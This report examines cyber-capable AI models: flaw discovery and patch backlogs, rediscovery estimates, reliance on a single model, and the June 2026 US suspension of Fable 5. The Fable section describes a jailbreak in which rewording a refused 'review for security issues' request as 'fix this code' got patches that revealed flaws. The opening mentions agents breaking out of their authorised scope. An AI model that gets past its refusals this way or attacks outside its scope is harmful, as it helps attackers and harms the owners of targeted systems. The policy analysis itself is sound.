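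The customer can do all of this and still not know how often the model will try to leave its scope. The developer has to supply that figure, preferably with an outside check, because the customer can't inspect the training and will rarely do enough runs to measure a rate as low as 0.07%.

Someone also has to detect a break-in after it happens. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected theirs. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own transcripts, some of which dated from April. It keeps customers' records for at most 30 days, so a similar search in July would miss an April break-in by an approved customer's agent unless the customer had kept its own logs.

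## Finding flaws faster than they can be fixed

The main argument for accepting the risk of leaks and out-of-scope attacks is that defenders with cyber-capable models will remove flaws before attackers can use them. Defenders have found a great many, but writing and installing patches takes much longer than finding flaws.

### What defenders have found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, after a month, the programme had uncovered at least 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most of the first partners had each found hundreds of these, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

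One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Anthropic says Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could combine minor flaws and prove that a flaw was real by writing and running code that triggered it. Other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs but usually stopped before proving what an attacker could do with them.

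Cloudflare got these results with a system it built around the model. About fifty agents worked at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one part of the code. A separate agent tried to disprove every finding, and later stages merged duplicates and checked whether an outsider could reach the flaw. An organisation with the model but no engineers to build such a system would probably get worse results.

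Partners' later totals are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some partners. Outsiders cannot check these figures or see how many of the flaws the partners fixed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) had complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

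Mozilla's work on Firefox is better evidence of a benefit, because Mozilla fixed the vulnerabilities it found. While testing Mythos Preview, it found 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's researchers later used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more, all previously unknown and rated high severity by Mozilla. The model also showed that 30 known problems were more severe than Mozilla had thought, according to ETV Bharat.

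Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the flaws OpenAI found by early November, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*. Mozilla controls the code, testing and updates, so it can fix flaws quickly.

### What OpenAI's Linux numbers mean

In mid-October OpenAI ran a search for flaws in the Linux kernel that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. These flaws don't let an attacker in from the internet, but they are useful to one who has already stolen a login. The most detailed account is Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). With two figures from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, the results were:

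| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by agents | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents could reproduce on test machines | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Previously unknown flaws among the 948 | 588 |
| Critical findings sent to maintainers with proposed patches | 304 |

Press accounts disagree about how many of these flaws have fixes. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, wrote that the software's owners had patched all of them. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI finished its 10-day analysis, 61 of the 948 flaws had patches in the main version of Linux, 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion.

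Some accounts also leave it unclear whether the 61 patches resulted from OpenAI's reports. Subtracting the 61 patched flaws and the 299 under discussion from 948 leaves 588, the number of previously unknown flaws given in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI therefore seems to have treated the other 360 as flaws that someone else had already found. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that Linux's maintainers had made the 61 fixes on their own. It adds that OpenAI's patches were proposals for maintainers to consider, so although OpenAI wrote patches for 948 flaws, Linux users did not necessarily have 948 fixes to install.

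The run cost $1,279 per distinct flaw exploited. A July run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $513,690 and exploited 166 flaws, or about $3,100 each, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. All these figures come from OpenAI, and people still had to check the agents' results. In an early run, reviewers found that 20 of the 200 exploits reported as successful had used a different flaw from the one assigned.

### From a finding to a protected machine

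One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that could forge the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers.

For a flaw like this, Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. Too few people have the skills to do this work. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source code as serious, but reviewers had assessed only 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 were serious. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them.

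Anthropic then privately sends a report to the maintainers, who have to understand the flaw, write a patch and test it. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Letting a model write the patch saves some of this work, but Cloudflare saw a few such patches fix the original bug and break something else.

wolfSSL now has a patch, but that alone does not protect the devices that use it. Their makers have to add the new version to their own software, test it and distribute an update, which the owners then have to install. Anthropic's count of patched flaws does not measure this last delay, so the number of flaws that no longer threaten anyone is lower.

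Organisations also have more patches to install. ENTER.CO, citing Google figures, reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

### How many reported flaws have patches

Anthropic publishes totals for its scans of open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures and explains that "disclosed" means reported to maintainers, not made public. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities.

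| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was harsher. It compared 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, a rate of 0.6%. But most of the 37,966 never reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these "candidates" as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The German site KIberblick compared VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's data in *Glasswing* (2026) and also concluded that the data did not support part of the criticism.

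It is fairer to compare patches with the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic counts 629 patches that it knows of, or 12% of those reports, which is still low. The true share may be higher because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers have had little time to patch the most recently reported flaws.

The trend is more worrying than the percentage. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws and learned of about 100 patches a month. Reports without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, although some of those reports were mistaken or duplicates.

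Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers, who usually have to fix flaws through a process that involves several parties. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

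A backlog grows whenever valid findings arrive faster than maintainers fix them. If maintainers receive 1,000 valid findings a month and fix 600, the backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 2,400 after six months. If they worked through the reports in order, a flaw reported at that point would wait four months for a fix.

Maintainers can fix the most dangerous flaws first. If 300 of the 1,000 monthly findings were serious, they could fix all 300 and leave only minor ones in the backlog. That helps less than it used to, because a model may be able to combine those minor flaws into a serious attack.

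Invalid reports make the backlog grow faster. Suppose maintainers receive another 1,000 reports a month that are invalid, and dismissing each one takes a quarter as long as fixing a real flaw. Dismissing them all would take as long as 250 fixes, so maintainers could fix only 350 flaws a month, and the backlog after six months would be 3,900.

Some projects may already be catching up. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote on 8 November that "fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. He added that this sounded "lovely if true". But many companies pay people to work on Linux, and a project with one volunteer would find it much harder to keep up.

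### How a patch can help attackers

As with the OpenBSD fix, a patch can show an attacker where to look. If the new version of a program rejects messages longer than 512 bytes, an attacker has reason to send longer ones to machines that still run the old version. OpenAI expects that even less capable models may be able to write exploits for disclosed flaws.

Attackers can sometimes see a fix for open-source software before users can install it, because developers discuss changes in public and prepare patches before including them in a release. This may have been the case for the 43 Linux flaws with patches in preparation and the 299 under discussion.

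Anthropic currently waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it. From January 2027 it will wait 30 days. If a million servers need a patch and 30% of those still vulnerable install it each week, about 240,000 would still be vulnerable after four weeks. The delay protects them from attackers who need the details, but not from those who can work out the flaw from the patch.

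Installing patches faster would help, but only up to a point. Cloudflare spoke to more than one security team that aims to install patches within two hours of a flaw's publication. A team that needs a day to check that a patch has not broken anything else can meet that target only by skipping the check, and Cloudflare warns that the bugs this lets through tend to be worse than the original ones. It also recommends designing systems so that attackers cannot easily reach a flaw or use it to get into other parts of the system.

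### When two searchers find the same flaw

*Rediscovery* happens when people searching separately find the same flaw. If it is common, a defender who fixes a flaw probably removes one that an attacker would have found. But a flaw waiting for a patch is then also less likely to stay secret.

Researchers studied rediscovery before AI models could find flaws, partly because intelligence agencies were keeping flaws secret for their own use. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, phones and other software and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. The studies covered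 different kinds of flaws, and RAND's method could miss discoveries that outsiders also kept secret.

OpenAI's Linux run suggests more overlap today. Other people had apparently already found 360 (38%) of the 948 flaws it exploited. They may have found some of the 360 long before the run, so the 38% is not an annual rate and cannot be compared directly with the older figures. Linux was also getting unusual attention from people using AI to find flaws.

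There are signs of rediscovery elsewhere too. VulnCheck noted that another group, AISLE, had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported only two duplicates among Anthropic's findings. By November, VulnCheck counted 1,654. Rediscovery could explain part of this rise, but Anthropic may also have recorded earlier duplicates late or reported the same flaw twice.

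### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists use overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many marked fish are in a second catch. The same method, called *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many flaws a program contains:

estimated total = flaws found by A × flaws found by B ÷ flaws found by both

Suppose searcher A finds 100 flaws and searcher B finds 80, with 40 found by both. B found 40% of A's flaws. If B was equally likely to find any flaw in the program, B's 80 flaws are also about 40% of the total, so the program has about 200 flaws. Together they have found 140 different flaws, so about 60 remain.

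This works only if A's success at finding a flaw doesn't make B more likely to find it too. Two organisations using the same model break that condition, because the model finds some kinds of flaws more easily than others. Suppose a program has 200 flaws but the model can recognise only 100 of them. Organisation A finds 80 of those and organisation B finds 70. If their searches are otherwise independent, about 56 are the same. The formula gives 80 × 70 ÷ 56 = 100, half the real total. Having found 94 different flaws between them, the organisations might conclude that only six remain when there are 106.

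Users of different models can also find too many of the same flaws, because some flaws are easy for any model to see. Cloudflare found that other models spotted many of the same bugs, which suggests that this happens. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. It also requires both searches to cover the same version of the code. Mozilla had fixed the 271 flaws from Firefox 150 before OpenAI's later search, so GPT-6 Cyber could not find them again, and their absence from its results is not evidence of how many flaws remain.

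The overlap that distorts the estimate can help if someone steals access to the same model. In the example, A and B together find 94 of the 100 flaws the model can recognise. If they fix all 94, a thief who would have found 80 flaws with the model would find about five, a reduction of 94%. An attacker with a different model that can recognise a random half of all 200 flaws would find 53 instead of 100, a reduction of 47%.

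But only 12% of Anthropic's open-source reports have been patched, and if defenders fix the same share of the 94 flaws, the thief can still find about 71. Giving a model to more defenders can offset some of the extra risk of a leak, but only if they get the flaws fixed before the thief searches for them.

### Shorter deadlines

The risk of rediscovery has led Anthropic to give maintainers less time to fix flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) explains that Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and other flaws after 45 days. The change applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027; until then, the deadline is 90 days for all flaws. Anthropic says it based the 90-day deadline on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same bug.

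Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so many maintainers could meet the new deadline. But Anthropic already holds reports of serious flaws that have remained open for more than 90 days, and it is giving the maintainers 30 more days before it publishes those reports.

Rediscovery alone does not justify publishing an unfixed flaw. Even if attackers had independently found 38% of the open flaws, publication would reveal the other 62% to them. The earlier deadline makes sense only if it gets patches written sooner or helps users protect themselves in some other way. Anthropic will agree separate timetables for critical infrastructure, other software that is hard to update, and flaws that require changes to an internet standard, because the earlier deadline probably would not help in those cases.

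### The burden on maintainers

Maintainers were struggling with AI-generated reports before Mythos Preview. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) called poor reports written by language models "the bane of vulnerability disclosure programs". Mythos Preview's reports are correct much more often, but a correct report takes longer to deal with because someone has to fix the flaw. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

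Maintainers can also agree to receive findings that nobody has checked. By May Anthropic had sent them 1,129 such reports, and its OSS Scanner now also sends unchecked findings to maintainers who agree to receive them. Maintainers get the information sooner but have to sort real vulnerabilities from mistakes themselves. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

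Anthropic's own check of the scanner was much more favourable. According to The Geek's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*, Anthropic reviewed 97 serious findings from 48 projects and judged 85 suitable for reporting and only one a false positive. Both results may be right, because Anthropic checked only findings rated as serious, and a project can accept that a bug exists but decide that attackers cannot exploit it. The curl result still suggests that a scanner with a low false-positive rate can create a lot of wasted work for maintainers.

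Anthropic tries to reduce that work by including a patch or workaround in its reports where possible. It also agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a large batch, and offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra plan. OpenAI and its partner Trail of Bits provide security engineers who review findings before maintainers do, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). For the Linux flaws, OpenAI followed the maintainers' advice to send the most serious reports first. Engineers who check reports probably help an overworked volunteer more than another scanner would.

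Maintainers can also reduce the number of flaws that attackers can exploit by removing code that outsiders don't need or blocking their access to it. Anthropic tested this approach on 25 open-source projects, including OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. It found that users who had not logged in could reach code for an experimental feature that was switched off by default. OpenSSH's developers responded with a change that stopped these users from reaching about 20% of the code, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Users who haven't logged in can no longer exploit any flaws in that code, including undiscovered ones.

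## Dependence on one model: shared blind spots and sudden loss of access

When many organisations check their code with the same model, they all miss the flaws it can't detect. They can also all lose access to it at the same time, as Anthropic's customers did one evening in June 2026. Security researchers call this dependence a *monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

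### From Windows to shared algorithms

In 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists applied the idea to Microsoft Windows in the paper *CyberInsecurity*. Most of the world's desktop computers ran Windows, so an attacker could use one exploit against nearly all of them, and each infected machine could attack others. The Blaster worm had spread that way weeks earlier. Geer and colleagues wanted a greater mix of operating systems, because an exploit written for one usually fails on another. A mix is harder to manage, since administrators have to learn and patch several systems.

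Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nobody attacks it. In their model, two employers hire in turn from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own less accurate judgement. If both use the algorithm, the second employer's ranking has the same mistakes as the first's, whereas its own judgement would add new information because its mistakes would be different. They proved that each employer can be better off choosing the algorithm even when the two together hire worse people than if neither had used it.

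Companies that scan the same open-source library may all sensibly pick the same model, the strongest they can get. But the hundredth scan with that model adds little to the first 99, and a weaker model with different blind spots might add more.

### What a second model adds

Two scanners miss a flaw together with this probability:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

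For a program with 1,000 flaws and two scanners that each miss 10% of them, the result depends almost entirely on the last term:

| Overlap between the misses | Second scanner's miss rate on flaws the first missed | Flaws both miss | Flaws only the second finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10 (1%) | 90 |
| Partly shared | 50% | 50 (5%) | 50 |
| Identical | 100% | 100 (10%) | 0 |

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies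 had built them. These tests did not involve searching for software flaws, so they can't show which row of the table applies to scanners, but they suggest that the first row is too optimistic.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark contains 1,829 published flaws, of which Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 and Opus 5.5 about 342. If the misses were independent, the two models would have missed only about 36 of the same flaws. If Opus missed everything that Mythos missed, they would have shared all 190 misses, and running Opus as well would have found nothing more. The two models' scores alone aren't enough to tell which figure is closer to the actual overlap.

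Anthropic has also relayed a claim from an unnamed security firm that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tested.

If that is right, a company that uses several other models should add Mythos. Whether a company with Mythos should add the others depends on how many bugs they found that Mythos missed, which might be 200 or none. A model's results also vary from run to run, so another attempt might have caught some of the 100.

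After Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more, which is some evidence for using models from two developers. But GPT-6 Cyber was also about seven months newer, and newer models from the same developer find more flaws too. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws in Firefox as Mythos 5.1. Different blind spots may therefore explain only part of GPT-6 Cyber's result.

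Scanning code with a second model produces another list of findings that someone has to check, so it makes most sense for widely used code whose owners can act on the results, such as a browser or an operating system. Those owners could test both models on recent flaws that are absent from both models' training data, and count how many the second finds that the first missed. Human testers may add more than a second language model does, because they are less likely to share the first model's blind spots.

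### How Anthropic's customers lost two models in one evening

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the US government of the date several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

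Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company source said that at 1 p.m. they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

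The directive barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality as requests arrived, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

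| Model | During the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | No customer access | Back worldwide from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | No customer access until 26 June, then a set of US organisations | Anthropic still negotiating access for other partners on 30 June |
| Mythos Preview | Some early partners kept it | Not covered by the order |
| Opus 4.8 and other Anthropic models | Available as usual | Not covered by the order |

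The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, said Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos had confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing but learned it would no longer get access. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept the older model, so a partner could lose or keep access without knowing why.

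### What Amazon had found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability management company Luta Security, read Amazon's research paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked Fable to "review the code for security issues", it refused. When they wrote "fix this code" instead, it produced patches. They then turned its output into scripts for testing those patches, which took several manual steps.

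Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could locate weaknesses by asking a model to fix code, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. In one case Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model. Amazon's technique therefore doesn't seem to have unlocked anything that attackers couldn't already get elsewhere.

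Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made a similar distinction in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete autonomous attacks, and that Amazon was not claiming Fable could search the whole Linux kernel for flaws.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people who opposed the order. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. If she was right, the other critics were relying on descriptions of it. Still, anyone with Amazon's prompts could repeat the comparison with other models, so the comparison is more trustworthy than a claim that only Anthropic could check.

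### The government's reasons

The next day, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public account of the government's concern. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted abilities. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks also rejected Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, because he considered any bypass serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. His argument holds only if the bypass gave access to such a weapon, and Anthropic disputed that it did.

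Semafor's source, quoted in the same article, gave a second reason, which was that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this concern when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. If Chinese access to Mythos was the main worry, a better filter on Fable would have done little to address it.

An administration official gave Axios a broader reason, saying that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its own defences. This would explain why officials did not act against GPT-5.5 even though it could reproduce Amazon's results. It would also turn a dispute about one jailbreak into a general rule for capable models, although the executive order of 2 June had just ruled out a compulsory licence for them.

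The order ended in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 back to "certain trusted partners", but his letter mentioned no change for Fable, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos, the less restricted model, thus came back before Fable, which makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than Fable's safeguards.

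On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said in a statement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figures are right, she was wrong about the first part. But Anthropic admitted that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which is the drawback she had warned about.

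### What defenders lost

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the order left them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models, but she did not say how much less.

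Anthropic forecast that rivals would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. An organisation that lost all access to Mythos for the 19 days from 12 June to 1 July was therefore without it for roughly 5% to 10% of that period. One that got Mythos 5 back on 26 June lost slightly less time, and one that kept Mythos Preview may have lost very little.

The June suspension is a poor guide to how much damage a longer or later one would do. Fable had been publicly available for only three days, so few of its public users could have built important work around it. A similar order in November, after five months of sales, would probably have interrupted far more work.

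The wording of the order also created a problem for security teams with foreign staff. If Anthropic had been able to keep the models running for Americans, an international company might have had to bar some members of a team from a tool their colleagues were using. Gloster thought such restrictions could slow patching and push people towards workarounds that are harder to monitor. *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by AI Village, which runs public attack tests on AI models, pointed out that many open-source developers are not US citizens. Their software also runs on American machines, so restricting them can leave Americans less secure.

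Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, and that these models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The second point weakens the first, because defenders lose less if other models can do the same work. Both can be partly true, since a team checking one file could switch to GPT-5.5 with little loss, while a team using Mythos to combine flaws across a large system had no equal replacement.

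### Whether a government should be able to recall a model

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those conditions.

There are good reasons for such a power. A developer earns money as long as its model stays on sale, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether a jailbreak is serious. Officials may have intelligence they cannot share. Speed also matters because nobody can take back an exploit that an attacker already has, and a developer can switch off a hosted model in hours.

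Critics worried that developers might try to avoid another order by removing abilities that defenders need, since a model that writes good patches can also reveal flaws. They also worried that developers might cooperate less with the government. A cyber law expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer for government testing if it believed that inaccurate results could get its product taken off the market. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government before launch, but this did not prevent the order.

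Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, feared that companies would start competing for political favour. He had some grounds for this fear. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Kahn, citing Axios, reported that an unnamed official had objected to Moussouris's role because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes, but without published criteria, outsiders had no good way to check.

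A short pause would have been easier to justify than an order with no end date. If officials had a credible report of a dangerous jailbreak, they could have suspended the model for a few days while government testers tried the same prompts on older models. That would have settled much of the technical dispute with little disruption. Instead, the order lasted 18 days. Secret evidence about Chinese access might have justified a longer suspension, but a law could let a court or an independent panel examine such evidence without publishing it.

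Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

The June proposal did not specify how to combine the scores, and the method chosen could change the result. With scores out of 10, "fix this code" might get 1 and 2 on the first two criteria and 8 and 9 on the others, because it is easy to use but adds little. A universal jailbreak that only a few experts could operate might get 9, 9, 1 and 1. Both add up to 20, although the second could be far more dangerous if a state used it. A sensible scale would give a low rating to any jailbreak that adds almost nothing to existing tools,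 however easy it is to use.

### When a supplier withdraws access

Developers can also cut off a customer for business reasons. In August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end the programming tool Cursor's access to OpenAI models, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's.

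Programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor had no part in this dispute, but they faced a choice between changing their tool and changing their model. They had about 11 weeks to prepare, while Fable's users had a few hours at most. Cursor also offers models from other developers, so its customers could test a replacement before the proposed date without leaving the tool. Replacing the model would have been much harder in a security product built on only one.

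### Planning for the next interruption

Another order remained possible after June. *Anthropic Export Controls*, a report from the small news site The AZB, said the Commerce Department had reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments include giving the government early access to new models and telling it about significant jailbreaks.

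An organisation first needs to know where it uses each model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check coding tools, automated agents and outside services that may send requests to a restricted model, as well as staff who log in directly. Some programs request a model by a general name that points to the newest one, so they can start using it without anyone at the company deciding to. The firm also recommended recording when access to a model stopped and what replaced it.

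An older model from the same developer is the easiest fallback, because the contract and much of the software can stay the same. Opus 4.8 remained available throughout the June suspension. A team that switched from Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would find about 9% fewer flaws on CVE Rediscovery, if its approval also removed the safeguards on Opus. The loss might be larger on new flaws or long attacks. Greenberg Traurig warned that even this switch may need a review of data handling and promises to customers. That review is much easier to do before an emergency.

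This fallback is useless if the developer closes the whole account. A bank's red team could protect itself by also getting approval for OpenAI's Daybreak Red, but it should apply in advance. If approval took more than two weeks, as Anthropic's Red Team reviews currently do, a team that applied on 12 June might not have been approved until Fable was back. A second approval also adds risk, because it gives the bank another set of accounts and keys that someone could steal.

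Two suppliers can also fail for the same reason. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance per year of independently cutting the bank off, and there is a separate 2% chance that a government order stops both. The bank would then have about a 7% chance of losing its main supplier and a 2.2% chance of losing both. Nearly all of the 2.2% comes from the shared order. In late June the order on Fable overlapped with OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, but bank staff could still have used GPT-5.5.

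A company outside the United States may therefore want a fallback that no US order can switch off. An open-weight model running on the company's own machines meets that need, even if it finds fewer flaws. The company would have to keep the hardware ready and test the model regularly, since a copy left unused for a year may not work when needed.

A notice period helps when a developer withdraws a model for commercial reasons. A customer could ask for 90 days' warning, continued access to an older model during that time and a copy of all its stored findings. A contract cannot make a developer ignore a government order, but it can require the developer to tell customers at once which models the order covers and which remain available. In June that information would have been especially useful to Glasswing partners who did not know whether they could keep access to Mythos Preview.

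The team should also rehearse switching to its fallback model. It could turn off its main model for a day, run its usual scans with the fallback and compare the findings. If the fallback refuses many requests because nobody applied for the right access tier, the team can apply while it still has access to its main model.

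## How long restrictions hold as rival and open-weight models catch up

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Restricting access helps those defenders only until attackers can get the same capability from another model. The *protected period* is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and its arrival in a model that nobody controls, such as an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar window as "preparation time". Stolen weights would also end the period, though at first only the thief would benefit.

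Most defenders get less than the full period, because they have to wait for access and then for their fixes to reach users:

useful head start = protected period − wait for access − time to write and install a fix

The result is the time a defender can spend looking for flaws and still have the fixes in place before the period ends.

### One vendor's head start

A company that writes software for water utilities might have joined Project Glasswing on 2 June, 56 days after the first partners got access. On that day Anthropic predicted that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If one of them published its weights at the early end of that range, on 2 December 2026, the protected period would last 239 days. Assume that a patch takes 14 days to write, about the average Anthropic reported for serious flaws, and that the utilities then take 90 days to install it:

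239 − 56 − 14 − 90 = 79 days

The company could therefore look for flaws until 20 August. If it found one in September, some utilities would still be vulnerable when attackers got the model.

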